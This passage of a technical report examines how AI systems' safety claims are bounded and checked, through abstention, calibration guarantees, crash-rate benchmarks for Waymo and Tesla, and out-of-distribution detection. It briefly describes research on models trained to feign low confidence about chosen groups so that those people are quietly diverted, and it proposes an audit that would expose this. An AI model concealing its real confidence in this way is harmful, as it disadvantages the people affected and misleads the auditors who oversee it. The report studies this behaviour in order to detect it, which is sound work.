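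This happens because a confidence threshold removes the least confident answers first. If a model is usually right about a group, those answers contain a large share of its mistakes, so removing them raises accuracy. If the model has learned a misleading clue, it may be wrong with high confidence about people whom the clue does not fit, and the threshold does not remove those errors. Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric and reasonably regular distributions of confidence, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if the model starts above 50% on that group and lowers it if the model starts below.

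One remedy that has been tested is to train the model to do well on its worst group instead of on average. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The method needs group labels during training, which developers often lack.

Later work has tried to change the acceptance rule itself:

- Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, built a system that also abstains when a confident prediction looks unfair compared with the treatment of similar people, and gives a human reviewer the reasons. If a prediction looks both unfair and uncertain, however, the system reverses it, so an assessor should count these cases as decisions.
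- *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) deals with small subgroups, which confidence thresholds often exclude because the model has seen few examples of them. Its method uses evidence from the broader group to decide such cases, and abstains only if the evidence rules out every consistent prediction.

In the *FairlyUncertain* tests, abstaining reduced errors but did not make outcomes more balanced between groups. Methods that never abstained did best on five of six fairness measures.

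Exclusion can itself disadvantage people, apart from its effect on accuracy. Sargeant and colleagues describe how lenders can end up with a two-track process in which applicants from groups with little credit data go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. They argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010, even though the confidence threshold is the same for everyone. They prefer showing the officer every prediction, with a warning on uncertain ones, but say it is unclear whether this leads to better decisions.

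A dishonest company could also create the uncertainty on purpose. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) trained models to be less confident about chosen groups while still giving the right answers. A lender could use this to send unwanted applicants into a slow review without formally rejecting them. An audit of accuracy alone would miss the lowered confidence, so the researchers propose comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on test cases that include the affected people.

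Written conditions can have similar effects even when nobody intends them. The rewritten definition of "routine" excludes suppliers who send scanned invoices and those with fewer than three paid invoices in the past year. Many of these will be small or new firms. If manual processing takes two weeks longer, they will be paid that much later. The developer should report coverage, error rates and delays by type of supplier, so that the customer can see which suppliers are worse off.

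### The case for starting narrow

Narrow envelopes can still be worthwhile despite these drawbacks. In the invoice example, an enforced limit prevents 240 errors a month, and the customer doesn't have to wait for a better model to get this benefit.

A narrow system can also be widely useful. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes IDx-DR, which in 2018 became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that American regulators authorised in any medical specialty. It screens people with diabetes to find those who need to see an eye specialist, and the specialist makes the final diagnosis. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used it.

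Abstaining can also produce the information needed to widen the domain. Balsubramani describes a learner that starts with a list of possible rules, one of which is correct. It answers only when all the remaining rules agree. Otherwise it abstains, someone supplies the right answer, and the learner deletes every rule that would have been wrong. It never makes a mistake, and each abstention removes at least one wrong rule.

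With a million possible rules, this learner might abstain 999,999 times to avoid making any mistakes, whereas a version that may make one mistake abstains at most 2,000 times. Real developers rarely know that the correct rule is on their list, so these numbers do not carry over directly. But they suggest why a developer might begin with a very strict limit and relax it as evidence accumulates, at least where a single error is tolerable.

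The developer of the invoice agent could widen its envelope in the same way. While clerks handle the invoices with small price differences, the agent can prepare its own answers without paying anyone. A second clerk examines the cases where the agent and the first clerk disagreed, along with a sample of those where they agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. If the agent does well, the developer can propose adding that kind of invoice to the envelope. The developer should then test the wider claim on the following month's invoices, because the good results that led to the proposal may have been partly luck.

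## Checking the evidence offered inside the envelope

Once a developer has set the conditions under which its safety claim holds, an assessor must decide whether the test results support the stated error rate. Statisticians have methods that use test results to guarantee, with confidence c, that the error rate is at most r. These methods also set how certain a system must be before it acts.

### How a guarantee is produced

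Suppose the developer of the invoice agent wants to promise an error rate of at most 2% with 95% confidence. In addition to the six written conditions, the agent will decline any invoice if its confidence score is below a threshold. The developer has to find a suitable threshold.

It starts with a calibration set, a random sample of cases that have known answers and played no part in training the model. Here the set is 2,000 invoices that meet the six conditions. The developer sorts them by confidence score and counts the errors above several thresholds:

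| Invoices accepted | Errors | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 750 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 1,250 | 20 | 1.6% |

All four observed rates are below 2%, but the promise depends on the upper limit for the true rate. If the agent made k errors on n accepted invoices, that limit, b, is the solution of:

> Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j invoices out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate is b. δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, here 5%. For ten errors in 1,000 invoices, solving for b gives the 1.7% limit stated earlier.

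That limit holds for a threshold chosen in advance. A developer that tries many thresholds and keeps the best has more chances to be lucky. Selection with Guaranteed Risk, an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv, allows for this by dividing δ among the thresholds it tests. It tests about log₂ m of them, where m is the size of the calibration set. With 2,000 invoices that means 11 tests, each with a δ of about 0.45%:

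1. The algorithm starts in the middle, with the threshold that accepts 1,000 invoices. The stricter δ raises the upper limit from 1.7% to 2.1%, which is over the target, so the algorithm moves to a higher threshold.
2. It tries the threshold that accepts 500 invoices. The limit is 1.9%, so it can afford to accept more.
3. At 750 invoices the limit is also 1.9%, and the algorithm again tries to accept more.
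4. It keeps halving the remaining gap, then reports its last threshold and the upper limit there.

The agent ends up accepting somewhere between 750 and 1,000 of the 2,000 invoices.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network named five possible classes for each picture, and an answer counted as right if one of them was correct. They calibrated on about 25,000 pictures and asked for an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence. On about 25,000 other pictures, the system accepted 59% and was wrong on 1.9% of those. When the network had only one guess per picture, the system accepted 26% under the same target.

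*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats every threshold as unsafe until the data show otherwise. For each threshold, the developer calculates a p-value, which here is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly 2%. The p-values for the four thresholds in the table are about 0.3%, 0.3%, 1% and 18%.

The developer could divide the 5% among all its candidates, but with 100 candidates each p-value would have to be below 0.05%, and all four thresholds would fail. The method also lets the developer fix an order before looking at the calibration data, normally from the strictest threshold to the loosest, then test each threshold at the full 5% and stop at the first failure. The thresholds that accept 500, 750 and 1,000 invoices pass, and the one that accepts 1,250 fails. Because the developer fixed the order in advance, it can accept 1,000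 invoices, which it could not do by dividing the 5%.

An assessor should read the confidence level literally. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues allowed a 10% chance of failure, and the method missed its targets in 10% of the runs.

### The guarantee has an envelope of its own

Both methods assume that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same population as the cases the system will handle later. The guarantee therefore applies only where that assumption holds, which can be a narrower range than the envelope the developer wrote down.

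Suppose the 1,000 accepted invoices include 800 short ones, with four errors (0.5%), and 200 long ones, with six (3%). A new customer might have 70% long invoices and 30% short. The agent's expected error rate for that customer is 2.25%, above the promised 2%, even though every invoice meets the written conditions and the agent has not changed. The guarantee depends on the mix of cases, as the measured accuracy did in the earlier example of cats and dogs.

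Tests may also not be independent of each other. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence about its driver-assistance system for Europe, reports more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six cities, with no safety-critical events. If the tests were independent, they would support an upper limit on the event rate of about one in 77,000. But driving through the same roundabout 500 times gives much less evidence about roundabouts in general than driving through 500 different ones. The tests are therefore good evidence about those routes but much weaker evidence about the rest of Europe.

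More calibration data from the same source will not fix either problem. The developer has to sample from the places and customers it intends to serve, and recalibrate when it changes the model.

### Envelopes drawn around good results

The guarantee also fails if the developer chooses the conditions after seeing the test results. Suppose the agent processes 200 invoices without an error. The 95% upper limit on its error rate is then about 1.5%, because an agent with that true error rate would do this only 5% of the time.

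Suppose the agent's true error rate is 2% on every kind of invoice. The developer sorts 4,000 test invoices into 20 slices of 200, perhaps by the supplier's country. The chance that a given slice contains no errors is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%. The chance that at least one of the 20 slices contains no errors is 1 − (1 − 0.018)²⁰, or about 30%.

If the clean slice happens to be Portugal, the developer can name "invoices from Portuguese suppliers" as its envelope and claim an error rate of at most 1.5% with 95% confidence. The claim is false, but the developer can show an assessor 200 real invoices with no errors. With 100 slices, the chance of finding at least one clean slice rises to 83%.

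Even an honest developer who looks through the results for a pattern will probably find a reason why Portuguese invoices are easier, such as a standard layout.

The simplest remedy is to write down the envelope before testing and not change it afterward. This is often too strict, because test results are a good source of ideas about where a system works, such as the 40-line limit on routine invoices. The developer can keep a boundary found this way if it then tests the system on fresh data from inside that boundary. In 200 new Portuguese invoices, the agent would make four errors on average, and the chance of another clean result would be 1.8%.

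If fresh data are scarce, the developer can correct for the number of candidate slices. Dividing the 5% chance of error among 20 slices leaves 0.25% for each, which raises the upper limit for 200 clean invoices from 1.5% to about 3%. That limit is consistent with the true rate. With this correction, the developer would need about 400 clean invoices in the slice to support a limit of 1.5%.

The correction works only if an assessor knows how many candidates there were. The developer should therefore log every version of the envelope, including abandoned ones, with the date, the reason for the change and the data its staff had seen by then. An assessor can also use the log to detect whether the developer kept drawing fresh samples until one gave a clean result.

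### Comparing the system with people in the same conditions

Many developers claim that their system does better than people. Such a claim also needs a rate for people, measured inside the same envelope.

A matched comparison sets the agent's 1% error rate on routine invoices against the clerks' rate on routine invoices, not their 3% rate on all invoices. If the clerks err on only 0.5% of the routine ones, the agent errs twice as often as they do on the work it has taken over, even though its error rate is a third of their overall rate.

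Matching is harder on roads, because human crash rates vary so much from place to place. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles on the San Francisco streets it uses and 1.95 in Phoenix. It builds these benchmarks from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, then weights each small area by how much its own cars drive there:

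> Matched benchmark = Σ (share of the fleet's miles in area i) × (human crash rate in area i)

Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and six in its centre, and drive 80% of their miles in the suburbs. Their average for the city is 2.8. The right benchmark for a robotaxi fleet that drives 75% of its miles in the centre is 5, the rate human drivers would have with that mix. If the fleet has three crashes per million miles, its rate is slightly higher than the city average but 40% lower than the matched benchmark.

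The definition of a crash also has to be the same for Waymo and human drivers. Waymo must report many minor contacts that a human driver would never mention to the police, so it focuses on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. It adjusts the human injury crash rate upward because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes.

Comparing crash rates can mislead when they use different units. When two cars collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make the company look much worse than it is.

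### What Waymo's crash studies show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports these rates per million miles across five urban areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Matched human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

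The correction for unreported crashes does not explain the result. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters.

Waymo also takes some of the precautions against fitting a claim to the results. It says it publishes benchmarks and methods before using them, and it describes later changes in release notes. It also lets anyone download the mileage and a list of the crashes to repeat the calculation.

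Waymo's results for single cities need more care. It had no crashes with serious injuries in the Atlanta area, which it reports as a 100% reduction. But at the human rate, its 8.6 million miles there would have produced only about 1.9 such crashes, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, the human rate would have produced about ten over Waymo's 67 million miles, so a count of zero there is strong evidence of a lower rate.

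The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has checked Waymo's record using a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes involving vehicles able to drive themselves and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo did a larger share of its driving in Phoenix than people did, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the figure only to about 67%.

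Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there, so its true rate could plausibly have been anything from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times as high.

The San Francisco results depend heavily on the baseline. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. They used the average for the whole urban area, without weighting it towards the busy streets where Waymo drives or adding unreported crashes. The two figures also cover different periods. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city is about 76% lower than the human rate with the IIHS figures and 90% lower with its own. Waymo is ahead with either baseline, but the size of its lead is less certain than the company's percentages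 suggest.

Other limits apply to both studies:

- Neither adjusts for the time of day, and people crash more often late at night. The Waymo cities also have little snow, so the results say almost nothing about driving in it.
- Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, which left fewer people to injure. This affects injury rates, but it can't explain the lower rate of crashes overall.
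- Waymo pools all its software versions. Its figures therefore describe several years of service and do not establish the safety of the latest release.
- There are too few miles to compare deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so people would have had about six over Waymo's whole distance. Waymo would need to have had no more than one for the difference to be statistically clear.

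Critics also question the human benchmark, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues stress that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe". Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It points instead to a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covered 25 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury than people driving recent car models.

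David Zipper of MIT wrote in January that "we don't yet know" whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven one (Fortune, 2026). The IIHS study has since weakened that objection for the streets it covers. It does not address critics' point that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to new locations or other companies, so Waymo will need new evidence if it opens a service in a snowy city.

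### The dispute over Tesla's crash rates

Tesla's claims are harder to check. Its main driver-assistance product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, requires a driver to watch the road at all times. Tesla's headline figure is 5.3 million miles per crash. The Next Web notes that Tesla reports this figure itself and uses a different method from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator.

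Tesla does not know about every crash. NHTSA, the regulator, examined this while investigating the design of Autopilot, Tesla's older system. According to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a car can send crash data only if it has a mobile connection and the crash has not damaged its antenna. Even then, Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot switched on that Tesla's data system had missed, and concluded that the true crash rate was uncertain.

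Only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States involve an airbag deployment. If a company compared its own airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes, a system as safe as the average driver would appear more than five times as safe.

Tesla avoids that comparison. It bases its human benchmark on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and argues that these are the closest match in federal data to the major collisions it tracks. But a vehicle may need towing after a crash in which no airbag deployed. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that such crashes count against human drivers but not against Tesla, which biases the comparison in favour of FSD.

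Two American senators raised further objections in a letter to NHTSA that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June:

- Federal data include a separate category for airbag crashes, which Tesla could have used.
- Tesla compares its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
- Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from a dangerous manoeuvre and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla does not count the crash against FSD.

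In a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026), 10 of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method said its report amounted to misleading marketing.

Tesla acknowledges that its estimate for the average American driver depends on assumptions that could raise or lower it. For example, it uses data from its own manually driven cars to estimate how the national crash rate splits between highways and other roads. It says the comparison between Teslas using FSD and Teslas driven by hand is stronger evidence, because the cars are similar and send data in the same way.

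This is a reasonable defence on two points. The comparison largely removes the difference in vehicle age, and missing data should affect both groups to some extent. But drivers choose when to switch FSD on. If they use it on easy roads and take over in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, FSD will have the lower crash rate even if it drives no better than they do. Tesla would need to match the two groups by road, weather and time, much as Waymo matches by area. Even then, the result would describe FSD with a driver supervising, attentively or not, so it could not support a claim about cars with nobody at the wheel.

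Tesla's robotaxis in Austin show how much a change of definition can alter a crash rate. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or about one every 57,000 miles. That is about 93 times the rate in Tesla's headline figure for FSD. Most of the gap could come from counting minor crashes, driving only in a city or running a different service, so the two figures can't show how the robotaxis compare with supervised cars.

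Outsiders cannot settle the dispute with the public record. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and the senators say that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds crash details as confidential. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described the crashes using these partly redacted records. Without the mileage, outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate from such reports. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require companies to report mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised operation.

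## Detecting at run time that the system has left its envelope

Good evidence about cases inside the envelope protects a customer only if a boundary detector screens out cases beyond it. Developers build two main kinds of detector. One applies rules to measured conditions such as location, speed, light or the total on an invoice. The other is a statistical model that estimates how closely a new input resembles the system's training data.

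### Rules on measured conditions

A rule compares a measurement with a written limit. The campus shuttle can compare its position with a map of the campus and its rain gauge reading with a limit of 10 mm/h. The six conditions for a "routine" invoice are also rules.

Rules are easy to audit. If the software refuses an invoice, its log can show that the total was €5,200 and the limit €5,000. A tester can try values on either side of each limit (€5,000.00 and €5,000.01), then delete a field to confirm that the software refuses any invoice it cannot check. The tester should also compare each sensor with a more accurate one. If the shuttle's gauge can read 1 mm/h too low, the shuttle has to stop at a reading of 9 mm/h to stay within its 10 mm/h limit.

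A rule can catch only what its author wrote down. Suppose a fraudster changed a supplier's bank details four months ago. The account on a forged invoice now matches the supplier's record, and the lower limit for recently changed details no longer applies because it expires after 90 days. If the invoice also quotes an open purchase order, it can pass all six conditions.

Measurements can also arrive late. Suppose the shuttle's gauge averages rainfall over the past minute, and the rain suddenly increases from 4 to 16 mm/h. The average takes 30 seconds to reach 10 mm/h, and in that time a shuttle travelling at 15 mph covers about 200 metres. The written condition holds throughout, but the rain on the road is heavier than the developer intended to allow.

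Some conditions have no sensor of their own. A car has no instrument that measures whether the camera can see well enough, so the developer must use a substitute. For glare, software could calculate the sun's position from the time, the place and the car's heading, and warn the driver before the car turns into low sun. But this method would give many needless warnings when a cloud or a building was blocking the sun, and it would never react to dust.

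### Statistical detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Researchers call the statistical approach out-of-distribution detection. The detector scores each input and accepts it if the score is above a threshold. The score may be the model's confidence in its answer or a measure of how close the input is to the training examples once the model has turned both into lists of numbers.

Such a detector can react to combinations that nobody thought to write down. This partly answers Ryan and McDermid's objection that people describe a domain in human categories.

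But how familiar an input looks is an imperfect guide to whether the agent will handle it safely. A detector may reject an invoice because of the supplier's new logo, even though the agent would process it correctly, and may accept a forgery copied from a genuine invoice. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined detectors that rely on a classifier's confidence or internal features. They argue that training a classifier only to separate cats from dogs need not teach it to recognise that an aeroplane is neither. It may confidently label the aeroplane as one of the two if the picture contains a feature that distinguishes them. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

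Statistical detectors are harder to test than rules because the tester needs examples from outside the envelope, and there is no complete list of those. The two most useful figures are the catch rate, which is the share of outside cases that the detector refuses, and the false refusal rate, which is the share of inside cases that it refuses by mistake. Researchers often report only the AUC instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen inside case scores higher than a randomly chosen outside one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds and a customer uses only one, an assessor should ask for both rates at the customer's threshold.

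The catch rate also depends on which outside cases the tester used. A developer that tuned its detector on foreign-currency invoices should test it on a kind of outside case it did not use for tuning, such as invoices without a purchase order. The result will not cover kinds that nobody has collected, but it gives some idea of how well the detector catches unfamiliar kinds.

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms when unusual inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of unusual invoices and wrongly refuses 5% of routine ones. If only 100 of a customer's 10,000 invoices are unusual, it correctly refuses 90 and wrongly refuses 495, so about 85% of its refusals are mistakes. Clerks who see this every day may stop taking refusals seriously, and the developer will be tempted to loosen the threshold.

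Developers can combine both kinds, using rules for everything they can measure and a statistical detector for whatever passes the rules. Language models can also decline tasks themselves, which developers need to test separately.

### What imperfect detection does to the error rate

Return to the original 10,000 invoices, of which 7,000 were routine and 3,000 unusual, and suppose the developer installs the same detector:

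| | Routine | Unusual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices received | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Invoices accepted | 6,650 | 300 | 6,950 |
| Agent's error rate | 1% | 11% | 1.43% of accepted invoices |
| Errors on accepted invoices | 66.5 | 33 | 99.5 |

The developer's claim of a 1% error rate on routine invoices is still true. But the customer gets an error rate of 1.43% on the invoices the agent accepts, and a third of those errors are on invoices outside the envelope. Coverage is 69.5%, almost the same as the 70% that perfect detection would give, so coverage alone would not reveal the problem.

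In general, let p be the share of cases inside the envelope, f the false refusal rate, d the catch rate, and r₁ and r₂ the error rates inside and outside. Then:

> Accepted error rate = [p(1 − f)r₁ + (1 − p)(1 − d)r₂] / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

For a customer whose invoices are half routine and half unusual, the same agent and detector give an error rate of 1.95% on accepted invoices. To lower the first customer's rate to 1.1% without refusing more routine invoices, the detector would have to catch about 98% of the unusual ones.

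Imperfect detection is still well worth having. If clerks with a 3% error rate handle the 3,050 refused invoices, they add about 92 errors, for a total of 191. The total would be 160 with perfect detection and 400 with none.

All these figures assume that, within each group, the agent makes mistakes as often on the invoices the detector accepts as on those it refuses. The three kinds of unusual invoice show how this assumption can fail. If all 300 missed invoices have only a small price difference, where the agent errs 4% of the time, the error rate on accepted invoices is 1.13%. If all 300 lack a purchase order, where it errs 20% of the time, the rate is 1.82%.

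The result is worse if the same fault makes both the agent and the detector fail. If software misreads €48,000 on a scanned invoice as €4,800, for example, the detector may let the invoice through and the agent may enter the wrong amount. If that happened with all 300 missed invoices, the error rate among accepted invoices would be 5.3%, though the detector's catch rate would still be 90%.

A developer can avoid the assumption by testing the agent and the detector together. It takes a random sample of all incoming invoices, lets the detector accept or refuse each one, and counts the agent's errors on those accepted. Testing the two parts separately helps to explain the result but cannot replace the joint test.

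### When no detector can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that when a detector is trained only on cases from inside the envelope, it is often impossible to guarantee how well it will catch every kind of outside case. For example, a developer often could not guarantee that the detector will catch 90% of unusual invoices of every kind, including kinds it has never seen.

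In their setting, inside cases follow one probability distribution and outside cases follow another, which the developer does not observe during training. If a share α of the cases in use come from outside, a detector h has an overall risk of:

> R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

R_in is a detector's average loss on cases inside the envelope, and R_out is its average loss on cases outside it. The developer picks a family of possible detectors and a method that uses the training data to choose one. Detection is "learnable" across a range of situations if, given enough training data, a single method gets as close as desired to the lowest risk any detector in the family can achieve in each situation.

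The first obstacle is overlap between inside and outside cases. Suppose some forged invoices match genuine ones in every field. The best detector accepts all invoices with those contents if 1% of them are forged, and refuses them all if 99% are. But the training set contains only genuine invoices, so the method produces the same detector in both situations, and that detector must do badly in at least one. Fang and colleagues proved that no method can succeed across all values of α if inside and outside cases overlap and the family of detectors it chooses from includes a near-perfect one for each group. Almost any useful family meets the second condition, because a detector that accepts everything is perfect for inside cases and one that refuses everything is perfect for outside cases.

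Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. Suppose the training set contains invoices for €100 and €102, and a new one arrives for €101. It probably belongs with the other two, but nothing in the data rules out an outside group that falls exactly in the gap. The proof for this case makes three assumptions about the family of detectors:

- for any given case, at least one detector in the family would refuse it;
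- there is no upper limit on how many different cases a detector in the family can accept;
- the family has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that its detectors can divide into two groups in every possible way.

For detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues found that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but it is so large that meeting this condition offers little practical reassurance. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for the AUC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, so switching to that measure does not solve the problem.

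Their results are better when images outside the envelope differ clearly from those inside it in both content and style. They conclude that developers should not expect any one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that knowing only that inside and outside cases never overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the amount of training data may differ from one situation to another. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection becomes learnable if the developer knows a minimum distance that separates every outside case from every inside one. The detector can then accept a new case only if it lies within that distance of a training example. If the inside region also has a known maximum size, the developer can work out in advance how many examples are needed for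 a given accuracy.

A minimum distance is plausible between an invoice and a holiday photograph, but not between light fog and thick fog, because fog thickens gradually. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that current detectors may do well partly because popular benchmarks have this kind of separation. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a detector will notice a gradual change.

These theorems do not apply to written rules, which draw on knowledge from outside the training data. For example, the customer keeps a list of approved suppliers, so nobody has to infer it from past invoices. Where a condition changes gradually and a sensor can measure it, a numerical limit is usually better.

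### Guarantees that use the incoming cases

Stronger guarantees are possible if the learner can examine the new cases before answering, even without knowing the right answers. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) gave their algorithm labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test cases. The test cases could be anything, including inputs chosen by an adversary who knows exactly how the algorithm works.

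The algorithm first fits a rule to the training data. It then searches for other rules from the same family that agree with the first on the training data but disagree with it on many of the test cases. It abstains on any test case where one of these rules disagrees with the first. It resembles Balsubramani's learner, which answers only when all the remaining rules agree.

With enough data, the system will probably have a low error rate on the test cases and will rarely abstain on cases like those in training. This guarantee does not contradict the impossibility results, because the system does not have to identify outside cases and may answer an unfamiliar case if it gets the answer right. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the system abstains on unfamiliar cases, so it might decline nearly all of a customer's invoices if they are very unusual.

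The guarantee assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known family with a limited VC dimension. Large neural networks are so flexible that a useful guarantee of this kind would need far more data than most developers have. Some systems also have too little time to collect a batch of inputs before checking them. An invoice agent can wait until evening and examine the whole day's batch, but a car that drives into a dust cloud has to detect the change immediately.

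*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) describes a learner that makes a single decision for the whole batch, by testing unlabelled cases from the new setting against labelled training cases. If the batch passes, the learner supplies a classifier that is very likely to have a low error rate in the new setting. If it fails, there is no guarantee. The definition also requires the test to pass, with high probability, when both sets of inputs come from the same distribution, so the learner can't just fail every batch.

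A test like this would suit a developer deciding whether to offer its existing claim to a new customer. So far the proofs cover simple families of rules, such as decision trees and rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold. They also require training inputs with a mathematically convenient distribution, such as the bell-shaped Gaussian. Real invoices are unlikely to follow such a distribution, so a developer cannot yet use the method to certify an agent built on a language model. The developer can still follow the same procedure by running the agent on a sample of the new customer's invoices and checking the answers before the claim takes effect.

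### Tesla's detector for poor visibility

Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD, which relies entirely on cameras to sense the road, is the clearest public example of a disputed boundary detector. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view was too poor and warn the driver. The regulator calls this software a "degradation detection system".

In October 2024 the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation (PE24031) covering about 2.4 million vehicles, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By the time the agency closed this stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or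 did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. The agency was concerned about glare and "airborne obscurants" such as fog and dust.

Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The glare or dust that hides a car from the driving software may also prevent the detector from recognising the problem, because both depend on the same cameras. The two therefore cannot be assumed to fail independently.

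A late warning can be almost as bad as none. At 65 mph a car travels about 29 metres a second, so a driver who gets two seconds' notice has about 58 metres to look up, understand the problem and brake. A test that checks only whether a warning appeared would count this as a success, so the tester should set a minimum warning time and count any shorter warning as a miss.

Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is a weak result, because the update would probably not have affected the other six crashes and might not have prevented those three.

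The nine crashes cannot be used to calculate a catch rate. NHTSA selected them because something had gone wrong, so they exclude every occasion when the software warned the driver in time for a safe takeover. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all such crashes, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on the day it closed the first stage. The new investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and will examine six more incidents that may be related. The agency was concerned about both the original detector and the updated one, but did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Transport Topics reported that an engineering analysis could give the agency grounds to seek a recall.

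On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests. Several of the questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) would be useful to anyone assessing a boundary detector:

- How many correct detections, missed detections and false alarms did it produce in testing, and at what threshold?
- How many training and test examples included fog, glare or airborne dust?
- How long does it take to recognise a problem after it first comes into view, and how much longer to warn the driver?
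- Which conditions can it not recognise at all?
- When the company changed the software to reduce false alarms, did the detector miss more real problems?

The agency's question was about false alarms, which create the same temptation here as in the invoice example. Tesla's software may brake or slow down needlessly when it wrongly detects poor visibility. The agency also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even a detector that works perfectly may protect no one if the driver does not notice the warning. How the car should then respond and hand over control is a separate problem.

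NHTSA also asked whether Tesla's public statements matched what the system could do. In one of them, chief executive Elon Musk responded to a post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. He wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla also posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe these statements have less reason to watch for the conditions that the detector may miss.

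Tesla has said that a newer technique, "direct photon counting", eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. If so, glare would no longer take the system outside its envelope, and the detector would matter less in glare. NHTSA requested the test results, a list of the cars that have the feature, and Tesla's assessment of whether the technique would have helped in each crash.

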